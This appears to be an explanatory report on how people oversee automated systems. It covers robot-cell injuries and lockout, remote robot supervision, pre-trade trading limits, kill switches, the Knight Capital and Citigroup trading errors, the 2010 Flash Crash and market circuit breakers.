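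Layne found 41 deaths. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the victim. At least 24 people died during maintenance, and the kind of maintenance is known for 17 of them. Twelve of those 17 were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. These jobs are mostly short and unplanned, so a worker may be tempted to skip the lockout.

Injuries are far more common than deaths. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) used a keyword search to find 2,399 claims in the state's insurance records. Three reviewers read each claim and confirmed 1,076 as robot-related. About 85% of these involved at most seven days off work. In at least 202 cases, the robot had no power. A lockout prevents a robot from striking someone, but it doesn't prevent falls or overexertion, which together made up 31% of the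 claims.

The study classifies 76% of the claims as involving collaborative uses of robots. That category includes ordinary factory work such as welding and material handling, so the figure doesn't mean that arms sold for work beside people caused most of the injuries. The study also doesn't break the injuries down by the task under way, so it can't show how many happened while someone was clearing a jam.

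Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, identified 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the severe injury reports that employers file with OSHA. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mainly amputating fingers or breaking bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking legs and feet. The researchers called for sensors that detect individual limbs, since a system designed to detect a whole person may miss a hand.

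All three studies probably undercount. A search for "robot" misses a report that mentions only a "manipulator". Ohio's insurance data exclude most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves, and many robots work in large factories. Some injured people never file a claim because they fear retaliation or don't understand the system. None of these records includes near misses, such as a robot arm that starts moving just after a worker steps back.

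### Whether fewer entries make a cell safer

By preventing jams, a company can reduce how often people enter a cell. The expected number of injuries is the number of entries multiplied by the average risk of injury per entry. If a factory cut entries from 1,000 a year to 100, the average risk would have to be ten times as high to cancel out the benefit.

As jams become rarer, entries could become more dangerous, because workers get less practice, the problem Bainbridge described for plant operators, and the jams that remain may be the awkward ones. But rarer jams also make it easier to find time for lockout. At six minutes each, 30 lockouts a day take three hours, which puts workers under great pressure to skip them, while two take only 12 minutes.

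Maintenance appears in the records of 8 of the 19 deaths from 1992 to 2004 (42%) and 16 of the 22 from 2005 to 2017 (73%). This doesn't necessarily mean that entering robot cells became more dangerous, because better records could explain the whole increase. Layne points out that the descriptions became more detailed. The number that named the type of robot also doubled, from 10 to 20.

Robot-related injury claims in Ohio fell by 51% over 20 years, according to Suresh and colleagues. Claims for injuries that kept someone off work for eight days or more fell by 61%, compared with 48% for less serious ones. If the interventions people still make inside cells had become much more dangerous, the serious claims would probably have fallen more slowly than the others. But the claims cover all work around robots, and the researchers couldn't calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee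 numbers. Safer cells, fewer workers or less reporting could all have contributed to the fall.

Deaths stayed between seven and nine in each period of five or six years, while worldwide installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 a year in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. If the number of robots in the United States also grew substantially, the risk per robot probably fell. This fits the view that fewer entries make a cell safer overall, but it doesn't show how the risk of each entry changed. To measure that, factories would have to record how often people go in, for what task and whether they lock out the power, and compare these records with injuries.

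### Helping robots from a distance

A person who helps a robot remotely can't be hit by it. Remote help is harder to arrange for a jammed press than for a warehouse robot that can't find a way round a pallet, or a humanoid robot that needs to be told which box to pick up. Someone at a screen can mark a new route for the warehouse robot, but if a strap has caught in its wheels, a person still has to go to it. In one of the deaths that Layne describes, a worker was trying to remove debris from a driverless forklift when it started again and crushed them.

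Counts of human help should separate remote help from visits to the robot. Suppose a warehouse has 100 robots and each needs help once every ten hours. Staff then intervene ten times an hour, nine times from a screen and once in person. The company could report ten interventions per 100 robot-hours, or one if it counts only visits. The higher figure is a better measure of how independent the robots are, while the lower one is a better measure of how often people are exposed to injury.

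Remote help also creates a new danger, because someone in another building could restart a robot while a colleague has a hand in it. An arrangement that OSHA calls "single point of control" prevents this by allowing only one control station to start the robot, with no other able to override it. The worker beside the robot should have that control until she has finished.

### How experience affects intervention

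A remote supervisor also has to judge when to help, and stepping in too early can make things worse. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* with 27 staff and students from the Australian research agency CSIRO and Monash University. Each participant watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could intervene once in each by marking a point for it to drive to. Participants all saw the same recording of the robot until they intervened, and the researchers then simulated what it would have done with the new instruction.

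Each tunnel included a planned failure, such as a narrow passage where the robot got stuck. The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 people with moderate experience and the five with substantial experience, who more often gave the robot time to recover by itself. The robot explored significantly more ground with help from either of the more experienced groups than it did alone, but not with help from novices.

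In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. Its only serious mistake came late in the run, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter new one, and few participants noticed. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, about the same as the most experienced group (6.8) and higher than the group in between (4.2), though only 19 people answered this question.

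These results are tentative. Only five participants were experienced, and the researchers sorted people into groups afterwards, based largely on their own reports. The statistical tests also seem to treat the 108 runs as independent, although each person completed four, which would make differences between groups look more certain than they are. Participants couldn't correct a bad instruction, and nobody was at risk of injury.

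Most participants, especially the novices, preferred the robot to ask for help, which would spare them from judging when to step in. But the robot that took the wrong tunnel was still driving normally. As with the Waymos that drove into closed lanes, nothing obvious would have prompted it to ask.

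## Limits that check every trading order

Trading firms put an automatic check, called a pre-trade control, between the trading program and the exchange. It compares each order with limits that people set in advance, and blocks the order if it exceeds one. The volunteers who supervised a robot in a tunnel could watch it for a while before deciding whether to step in, but nobody has time to review a single order in the fastest trading, because rival programs may be only a few millionths of a second behind.

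### From a price change to an order

Suppose a firm is offering shares at £10.00 on the London Stock Exchange when a jump in Chicago share-index futures makes the shares worth about £10.02. Anyone who buys at the old price gains about two pence a share. Rival programs send orders to buy, while the firm's program tries to cancel the offer. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so the firm normally avoids the loss only if its cancellation arrives before the rivals' orders.

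The programs receive price changes through the exchanges' data feeds. At each exchange, a computer called the matching engine pairs buyers with sellers, and another computer publishes the results in small packets of data. The trading firm's receiver decodes each packet and updates its own copy of the order book, which lists the current offers to buy and sell. The trading program then decides whether to send an order, and the risk check passes or blocks it. At the exchange, a gateway makes further checks and translates the message. A sequencer then puts the messages from all the gateways into a single queue for the matching engine.

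In *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, Maciejewski (2026) timed the data feed of CME, a Chicago derivatives exchange, and a receiver he built. The London figures come from Aquilina and colleagues.

| Step | Time | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange publishes market data | At most one packet every 7.5 microseconds | CME |
| The firm's receiver updates its order book | About 1 microsecond | Maciejewski's receiver |
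| The firm reads a message from the exchange, decides, checks its order and sends it | 17 microseconds at the fastest | London, 2015 |
| The exchange checks, queues and processes the order, then replies | About 150 microseconds | London, 2015 |

These times can't be added together, because they come from different markets about a decade apart. Neither study measures the firm's risk check separately. The London clock was at the outer edge of the exchange's network, so everything inside a trading firm appears as one interval. If the fastest firm checked its orders, the check took less than 17 microseconds.

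A firm has a strong reason to keep the check fast. If the check adds a delay of 10 microseconds, the firm loses every race it would have won by less than that. In the time available, the check can compare an order with a few stored numbers, but it can't work out whether the order makes sense.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market data show who traded but not who tried and failed, so a race between traders looks like any other trade. Aquilina and colleagues identified the losers from failed messages in data that the UK's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), had required the exchange to hand over. The data covered 43 trading days between August and October 2015 and included all of the roughly 2.2 billion messages about the 350 largest UK shares.

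The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel at the same price, on the same side of the market, in the same share. At least one had to be trying to trade, and at least one had to succeed and another fail. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. This limit was the exchange's response time plus the 29 microseconds that the fastest firms needed to react to the public data feed, up to a maximum total of 500 microseconds.

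The 100 largest shares averaged 537 races a day each, or about one a minute, and the next 250 averaged 70. The winner's most common margin was 5 to 10 microseconds, while the median was 46 and the mean 79. In about 4% of races, the losing message had reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange put it behind.

For the average share in the top 100, races occupied 0.043 seconds of the day but accounted for about 22% of trading volume. The percentage rose to 44% when the researchers counted messages up to three milliseconds apart as part of the same race.

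The average race was worth only about £2, but there were about 71,000 a day, and six firms won 82% of them. Some economists want to slow the market down so that who trades no longer depends on a few microseconds.

The London data are now eleven years old. Maciejewski studied more than a year of trading in futures on the Nasdaq-100 share index and found that CME's matching engine often processes consecutive transactions a fraction of a microsecond apart. Races may have become closer, but his data can't confirm it because the feed leaves out failed orders, and he doesn't try to explain why successful ones arrive so close together. He also found that the delay in publishing data grows about tenfold during bursts, so the programs' information is oldest when the market is busiest. Aldridge's *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) still cites the London study as the direct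 measurement of races, which suggests that no newer count has replaced it.

### What people do instead

In slower trading, a person may still approve orders. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) notes that some firms require a trader to authorise orders that a program has prepared. It still classes this as algorithmic trading if the program chose the price, quantity or timing, so the firm needs the same automatic limits as one whose programs trade alone.

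Where programs trade alone, people do most of their work before the first order. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires developers to test a program in an environment separate from live trading and check that it works with the exchange's systems. Someone chosen by senior management must then authorise its use. Before trading starts, the firm must limit the number of securities the program trades, the number of exchanges it uses, the price, value and number of its orders, and the positions it builds up.

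The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that firms usually introduced newly approved programs gradually. Some first sent small pilot trades and examined the results closely. Many repeated their full review when they moved an established program to a new market, where the same code may behave differently.

Changing the program can invalidate earlier tests. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting after they change a program's decision rules, its limits or its data supplier, or retrain a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large, untested change. For example, a program that becomes 2% more aggressive every week is 2.8 times as aggressive after a year.

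Under RTS 6, the trader in charge must monitor the program while it runs, and so must a risk-control team that doesn't answer to the trader. They may shut the program down, withdraw from the market in an orderly way or use a kill switch, which cancels the firm's open orders. They are on the loop for the program's behaviour over seconds and minutes, but only the limits can stop a single order in a race.

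### The checks on each order

A price collar blocks orders priced too far from the current market price. If a share trades at £10 and the collar is 5%, the program can't bid more than £10.50. RTS 6 requires collars to work over a period as well as on each order. Otherwise a program could buy four times, paying 4% more each time, and push the price up by 17% without breaching a collar that moves with the latest trade.

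Two limits apply to the size of an order, one to its value and one to the number of shares. If the only limit were 10,000 shares, a program could spend £20,000 on shares that cost £2, but £2 million on shares that cost £200. A value limit alone can fail when the price is wrong. An order to sell a million shares at a mistaken price of one penny has a stated value of £10,000, even if the shares are worth £10 million.

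A limit on total exposure caps the combined total of orders at the amount the firm is willing to risk. RTS 6 requires firms to count an order towards their pre-trade limits as soon as they send it. If a firm counted only completed trades, a program could send far too many orders before the first trades appeared in the total. The regulation also calls for exposure controls, where appropriate, on each client, security, trader and trading desk, and on the firm as a whole.

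A message limit restricts how many new orders, changes and cancellations a program can send. It protects the exchange from a flood of messages and slows down a faulty program. It doesn't restrict the money at stake, since a program allowed 100 messages a second can still send 100 large orders.

Finally, a repeated-order check counts how many times a strategy has run. After a set number of runs, the system switches the strategy off until a designated employee switches it back on. That employee is in the loop for the restart but did not approve any of the orders before it. Her role is like that of the operator who decides whether a robot cell can resume after a jam.

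### A program that sends too many orders

Suppose a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each to buy $50,000 worth of shares. Each order's price and size are normal, so they all pass the price and size checks. A supervisor needs ten seconds to notice the fault, understand it and stop the program. The table shows how much the program could order with different controls.

| What stops or slows the program | Orders sent | Time until it stops | Value of orders |
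|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor alone | 10,000 | 10 seconds | $500 million |
| A limit of 100 messages a second, then the supervisor | 1,000 | 10 seconds | $50 million |
| A total limit of $10 million | 200 | 0.2 seconds | $10 million |
| A limit of 50 repeated orders | 50 | 0.05 seconds | $2.5 million |

The $10 million limit stops the program in about the time a person takes to press a button in response to an expected signal. The monitoring alerts that RTS 6 requires may appear up to five seconds after the event. Without the limit, the program could have sent orders worth $250 million by then, and the supervisor would only be starting to work out what was wrong.

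The firm's loss is the difference between what it pays for the shares and what it later sells them for. If all the orders go through and the firm sells the shares for 1% less than it paid, it loses $5 million on $500 million of shares and $100,000 on $10 million. The larger purchase would probably also lose a higher percentage, because buying so many shares pushes the price up and selling them pushes it down.

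A tight limit can also block a sound program on a busy day. If the firm's legitimate orders sometimes total $40 million, a $10 million limit would stop profitable trades and might prevent the firm from selling shares it no longer wanted. Raising the limit to $50 million avoids this but lets the faulty program trade for a full second. The people who set the limit have to weigh the regular, visible harm from blocked orders against a rare loss they may never have seen.

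### The US and EU rules

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires automatic limits under its Market Access Rule. The rule, set out in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or alternative trading system, including those that let customers use their connection. A broker must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital threshold. It must also reject orders whose price or size is clearly wrong, or that look like duplicates.

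Brokers that give customers access to an exchange must generally keep direct and exclusive control of these checks. Otherwise, a customer in a hurry would have good reason to loosen them, and the broker might have to pay for the resulting trades. Firms test the controls periodically, and the chief executive certifies them every year based on those tests, according to the *Market Access Rule* guidance from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body.

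RTS 6 lists the required checks individually and covers in more detail how firms should develop, test and monitor their programs. But in both systems, firms choose their own limits. This makes sense because a $10 million exposure is large for a small firm and trivial for a large bank. A firm can therefore have every required control and still set its limits too high to prevent serious damage.

Exchanges provide a second layer of checks. In the UK, the FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* requires trading venues to apply their own price collars and limits on order value and volume. ESMA says firms shouldn't rely on these checks alone. An exchange can check only the orders it receives. If a firm sends $10 million of orders to each of ten exchanges, it has $100 million at stake, but each exchange receives only $10 million of orders.

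### What UK and EU regulators found

In August 2025, the FCA published its review of ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran the checks on an internal server that every order had to pass, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm.

The FCA also found weaknesses in how people managed the controls. Some firms hadn't clearly defined or recorded who was responsible for them. Some compliance staff, who are supposed to challenge the traders, had a weak understanding of how the controls worked. Some firms tested their programs in too few market conditions, and those that bought programs relied on the seller's simulations. Some lists of programs didn't name the people approved to operate each one, so if a program failed, a colleague could lose time finding someone able to stop it.

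The review offers encouraging evidence that the controls exist, but less evidence that they would work. The FCA describes examining the firms' own assessments and supporting documents, requesting data and holding meetings. It doesn't describe sending faulty orders through the firms' systems to see whether the checks blocked them. It also mostly refers to "some firms" without giving numbers, and the ten firms it reviewed can't represent the whole industry. For two of the firms, the FCA wanted more than a promise of improvement. Its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) says it used attestations with them, which are formal assurances from a firm.

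After a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022, ESMA and national regulators examined pre-trade controls across the EU in 2024. Most firms had built the controls into their trading, but their practices often differed and were "not always robust". In February 2026, ESMA drew on this work in a non-binding briefing on what supervisors should look for.

RTS 6 requires hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks as well. A hard block stops any order that exceeds a limit, and the trader can't override it. A soft block has a lower limit and warns the trader, who may still go ahead. With a soft block at $5 million and a hard block at $10 million, a trader could confirm an unusual $7 million order but not a mistaken $70 million one.

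The briefing also says that trading, risk and compliance staff should set the limits together. Traders know what a normal order looks like, but they also lose money when a limit blocks a good order. Risk staff have less to gain from a loose limit. Some firms outsource their risk management, and ESMA expects them to have someone in-house help set the limits.

### How limits fail

A firm may set a limit so high that it has no effect. With a total limit of $1 billion, the faulty program in the example would take 20 seconds to reach the limit, and the supervisor would already have stopped it after ten. Limits can also become looser without anyone changing them. If a share's price rises from £2 to £20, a limit of 10,000 shares allows orders worth ten times as much as before.

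ESMA wants firms to base their limits on quantitative data, revise them periodically and count how often each one triggers. If a limit has blocked nothing for three years, the programs may be working well, the limit may be far too high or someone may have disconnected it. The firm can find out by sending excessive orders through the check in a test system.

A limit can also miss a fault because of how it measures exposure. Suppose a program buys $50,000 worth of shares, sells them at a slightly lower price and repeats this 500 times a second. A limit on the firm's net position never triggers, because each sale cancels the purchase before it. If each round trip loses $10, the firm loses $5,000 a second, or $300,000 a minute. A limit on the total value of purchases and sales, or a check on repeated orders, would stop the program.

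Separate limits for each system can add up to far more than the firm can afford. If 20 programs each have a limit of $10 million, the firm could have $200 million of orders even if every program stays within its limit. Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lacked an effective firm-wide limit when a faulty program caused it huge losses in 2012.

A firm-wide limit is harder to enforce at high speed because programs in different places have to share one total. A signal takes about 32 milliseconds to travel from Chicago to London through optical fibre, so if a program waited for the latest total from the other city, competitors would always trade first. The firm can instead divide its limit among the programs in advance. For example, a firm with a $50 million limit and 20 programs could give each one $2.5 million. The programs then can't exceed the firm's limit, even without communicating, but a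 busy program may use up its share while others have plenty left.

A similar gap appears when a program splits one large order into many small ones to avoid moving the price. Suppose a trader wants to buy $5 million of shares, and the program divides the order into 100 pieces of $50,000. If a fault makes it keep sending pieces after the hundredth, each extra piece still passes the size check. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the original order, each piece and the running total of the pieces.

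People can also defeat a limit on purpose. A trader whose $12 million order hits a $10 million block could split it into two orders of $6 million. ESMA says a hard block should prevent this. Soft blocks are easier to get past, because a trader who sees many harmless warnings may dismiss the next one without reading it. ESMA recommends making the trader enter the order details again, which gives her a chance to notice an extra zero.

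Some blocked orders are legitimate, such as an unusually large sale for a client. RTS 6 allows a firm to send a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, but the exception must be temporary and apply to a specific trade. The risk-management team must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it. ESMA would not accept the head of the trading desk as the independent risk controller, because the head is too close to the traders a controller would have to challenge.

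## Stopping a trading system that has gone wrong

If a faulty program's orders pass the firm's limits, someone has to stop the program, usually with a kill switch. The switch works quickly, but people may take a long time to decide to use it. Knight Capital sent unwanted orders for 45 minutes in 2012, and a Citigroup trader needed almost 14 minutes to cancel a mistaken sale in 2022. When many firms' programs push prices down together, no single firm's switch can stop the fall, so exchanges also have circuit breakers that pause trading for everyone.

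### What a kill switch does

If a program is buying far too many shares, a trader or a member of the risk team can press a kill switch, or software can trigger it when losses pass a set amount. The switch first blocks new orders, because the program might otherwise replace the ones being cancelled. It then sends cancellations to every exchange where the program has open orders.

The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys notes that RTS 6, which the UK has kept in its own law, requires a kill switch to withdraw unexecuted orders immediately. A switch can cover one program, one trading desk or the whole firm. A narrow switch disrupts less of the trading that is working properly, but the person using it has to know which program is at fault, which isn't necessary with a firm-wide switch.

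Cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades. Suppose a faulty program has bought $30 million of shares and has 400 buy orders open, each for $50,000, when the firm uses its kill switch. Sellers accept 40 of these orders before the cancellations arrive, which adds $2 million. The switch cancels the other 360, but the firm still owns $32 million of shares it didn't intend to buy. If their price falls by 2% before the firm can sell them, it loses $640,000.

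A kill switch can also create a new risk. Many programs buy in one market and sell in another so that gains on one side offset losses on the other. If a program has bought $10 million of shares and its order to sell matching futures is still open, the switch cancels the order that would have protected the firm against a fall in prices. Someone then has to work out what the firm holds and how quickly to sell it, and needs a way to send those orders while the switch is blocking all others.

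Brokers and exchanges have their own ways to stop trading.

| Type of stop | Who or what triggers it | What it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's kill switch | The firm's staff or software | The firm's orders on all exchanges, or those of one program or desk | Everyone else's trading |
| Broker's kill switch | The broker | Orders that a client sends through that broker | The client's orders through other brokers |
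| Exchange's kill switch | The exchange, sometimes at the firm's request | One firm's orders on that exchange | The firm's orders on other exchanges |
| Circuit breaker | A price movement | Everyone's trading in one security or a whole market | Trading that the rule doesn't cover |

An exchange's kill switch is useful when a firm has lost its connection and can't cancel its own orders. All three kill switches require someone to identify the firm or client causing trouble. A circuit breaker doesn't, but it also stops traders who have done nothing wrong.

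### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 Knight Capital accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

The fault was in SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had written new code to let its customers join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, which was starting that day. The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The same order setting would start the new function on a server with the new code and Power Peg on a server with the old code.

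Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg unable to stop when an order was filled, and didn't retest it. In late July 2012 a technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

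When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending small orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this information to SMARS. From 212 customer orders, SMARS made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. The average trade was about 100 shares, so a size limit on each order would not have helped.

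Knight's technology staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made things worse because those servers then ran Power Peg too, though removing a new release is a reasonable first thing to try when something breaks on the day it goes live.

When the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more of 80 stocks than it had sold. In another 74 stocks, it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought, and would have to buy those shares back. Stopping the program left both positions in place. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by over 10%, so some other investors got much worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

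Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. By then Knight had merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

### When someone could have stopped Knight

People at Knight had several opportunities to prevent or limit the loss, but each required information or guidance that they apparently lacked.

| When | What they could observe | What they needed to know |
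|---|---|---|
| Late July | New code on seven servers and old code on one | That all eight servers should match |
| 8:01 to 9:30 on 1 August | 97 automated e-mails about SMARS with the error "Power Peg disabled" | That Power Peg was obsolete and no order should have reached it |
| From 9:30 | A large position growing in one account | That the account had a $2 million limit and SMARS was causing the growth |
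| During the repair | Orders still leaving the firm | That they should disconnect SMARS before finding the fault |

The e-mails gave Knight almost an hour and a half to compare eight servers, which was ample time. But Knight hadn't designed the e-mails as alerts, and the staff who received them generally didn't read such messages. Anyone who did read one would also have had to recognise the name of a function the firm had stopped using nine years earlier.

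After the market opened, senior staff noticed the growing position. Their risk screen showed what each account held but not its limit, so staff had to know the limits already. The screen gave no automatic warnings and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account holding the growing position also collected positions from several sources, which made it harder to tell where each one came from.

Nothing connected the account's $2 million limit to the systems that sent orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, counting purchases and sales together. At that rate, an automatic limit of $2 million would have triggered in less than a second. The SEC noted that one of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown that stopped certain strategies when they breached their profit-and-loss limits, but SMARS had no equivalent.

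A person could still have prevented most of the damage without understanding the fault. If the positions grew steadily, disconnecting SMARS after five minutes would have left Knight with about $740 million in positions instead of $6.65 billion. But SMARS handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, and disconnecting it would have left customers' orders waiting, so an engineer would hesitate to do it on her own authority. The SEC faulted Knight for not giving its technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

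Knight also had a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but didn't consider whether its other systems might send mistaken orders for different reasons.

### The Citigroup trader who overrode the warnings

Knight's staff had a risk screen that displayed no limits. On 2 May 2022, a trader in Citigroup's London business received hundreds of limit warnings and overrode every one that the system allowed traders to override. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the morning in detail.

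The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order was to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The trader checked the order's value in a field that depended on an outside price feed. The feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value.

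The system then displayed 711 warnings in one box, with only the first 18 lines visible. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and clicked the second without scrolling down. The hard blocks removed $248 billion of the order. A final box showed that about $196 billion remained, and the trader clicked "OK".

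| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:54 | The trader enters the order |
| 08:56 | The trader overrides the soft warnings and confirms the order |
| 08:56:40 | The trading program starts processing the order |
| 09:07 | The trader notices an unexpected position on a risk screen |
| 09:10:30 | The trader cancels the order, after several attempts |
| 09:31 | A monitoring team reports the problem by e-mail |

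The trading program was set to sell gradually over the day, so it sent the orders in small slices, which gave the trader time to discover the mistake. Other automatic controls suspended 242 of the orders, worth $163 billion, as they were trading. By the time the trader cancelled the rest, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, at about $100 million a minute. It lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the start of the sale, though the regulators say only that the two coincided.

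Two groups were supposed to be on the loop. The desk that normally monitored such trades had handed over to another at 08:48 because of staff leave. The replacement desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but didn't escalate them. Its staff phoned other trading desks and read news services to find out why the market was falling. According to the PRA, a separate team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent its e-mail 20 minutes after the cancellation and followed up four hours later.

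The trader caught the error on the risk screen. The trader expected the firm to hold a position of just over $1 billion that would gain if shares rose, but the screen showed a fast-growing position of $800 million that would gain if they fell.

Better warnings might have helped. Reading all 711 warnings at two seconds each would take almost 24 minutes, and few traders would do it. The only warning about the order's total value couldn't display the amount because of the missing data. However, the trader still went ahead after the final box showed $196 billion, almost 3,400 times the intended amount.

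A hard block on the total value would have prevented the sale. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but Citigroup did not add it in London until 11 days after the error. This limit is still 69 times what the trader meant to sell, and it would not stop a $3 billion mistake. Citigroup had also raised a price limit from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and had not reviewed it since. It returned the limit to 5% four days after the error.

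The two UK regulators fined Citigroup a combined £61.6 million, according to the Bank of England. The PRA considered the failings worse because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018.

### The Flash Crash and a five-second pause

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures.

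According to the report, investors were already nervous about European government debt. At 2:32 pm, a large investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so it would try to sell more as trading increased. If traders exchanged 100,000 contracts in one minute, it would try to sell 9,000 in the next.

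High-frequency trading firms bought some of these contracts and soon began selling them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before. This trading raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster, even though few people wanted to own the contracts. The price of the futures fell more than 5% in about four and a half minutes.

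At 2:45:28, the Chicago exchange CME automatically paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Its system does this when the next trades would push the price too far. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

A five-second pause is too short for people to work out what is happening, but it can still break a loop between programs. No contracts change hands during the pause, so a program that sells in proportion to recent trading volume has less to sell afterwards. Other traders' programs can recalculate their prices and place buy orders, which accumulate instead of being filled immediately. A person who stopped one firm's program would have achieved much less, because prices could collapse without any program being faulty, and stopping a high-frequency program would have removed a buyer as well as a seller.

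The pause covered only the futures, and many individual shares kept falling after it. Trading firms' own systems had stopped automatically because prices were moving so fast, and staff had to decide whether it was safe to resume. Each firm had good reason to stop, but together they removed most of the buyers. Some shares then sold for a penny each because the only remaining offers to buy were ones that firms had placed far from the market price and never expected to use. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. A kill switch that protects one firm can therefore make a crash worse when many firms use theirs at once.

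The recovery after the pause is good evidence that the pause helped, though nobody can know how the price would have moved without it. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the two regulators thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news. A pause can correct a temporary shortage of buyers, but it can't restore the price of a failed bank's shares, which really are worth less.

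People still disagree about what caused the crash. The two commissions expressed no view on their staff's findings. CME objected that the investor's orders made up only 1.3% of that day's trading in the contract, and that more than half of them went through while the price was rising. In 2015, the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. Some economists who examined the market data think it highly unlikely that his orders could have caused the crash, and that the staff's explanation fits the data better.

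CME's percentage is less persuasive than it sounds, because what matters is how much the investor sold in the few minutes when buyers were scarce. In any case, the price triggered the pause, so nobody had to decide whose orders were to blame.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

After the crash, US exchanges began halting individual shares. In the 2010 pilot, a share in the S&P 500 that moved 10% within five minutes stopped trading for another five, PLANSPONSOR reported. But a trade at an absurd price could still take place before the halt began. Since 2013, US exchanges have used price bands, which prevent such trades.

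During most of the trading day, the band for a large company's shares is normally 5% above and below the average price of the past five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can buy or sell below $95 or above $105. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for at least five minutes. Bands are wider for smaller companies and very cheap shares, and some widen near the end of the day.

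Price bands would not have reliably stopped Knight, because they limit only sudden jumps. A share price that rises by 0.5% a minute is only about 1.25% above its average for the past five minutes, which is well inside the band, but after 45 minutes it has risen by 25%. A limit on the firm's exposure also catches a slow accumulation of positions.

A separate rule halts the whole US share market when the S&P 500 falls far enough below its previous close. The table uses a hypothetical previous close of 6,000.

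| Fall | Index level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | A 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 pm or later |
| 13% | 5,220 | Another 15-minute halt, with the same exception |
| 20% | 4,800 | Trading ends for the day |

A fifteen-minute trading pause gives people time to read the news, check what their programs hold, raise cash and decide whether to switch the programs back on. In a five-second pause, software has to do almost all of this.

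### Whether halts calm a market

The market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020 as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm, though the exchanges were assessing a system they run themselves. The market didn't fall far enough on any of the four days to trigger the second halt. But on three of them the index closed lower than it was when trading stopped, including a fall of 12% on 16 March. The halts may have made trading more orderly, but they didn't stop investors from selling.

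Halts can also encourage the selling they are supposed to calm, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose trading will stop when the market has fallen 5%, and it is already down 4.5%. An investor who needs cash today has to sell before the halt, and if many people do the same, their selling triggers the halt.

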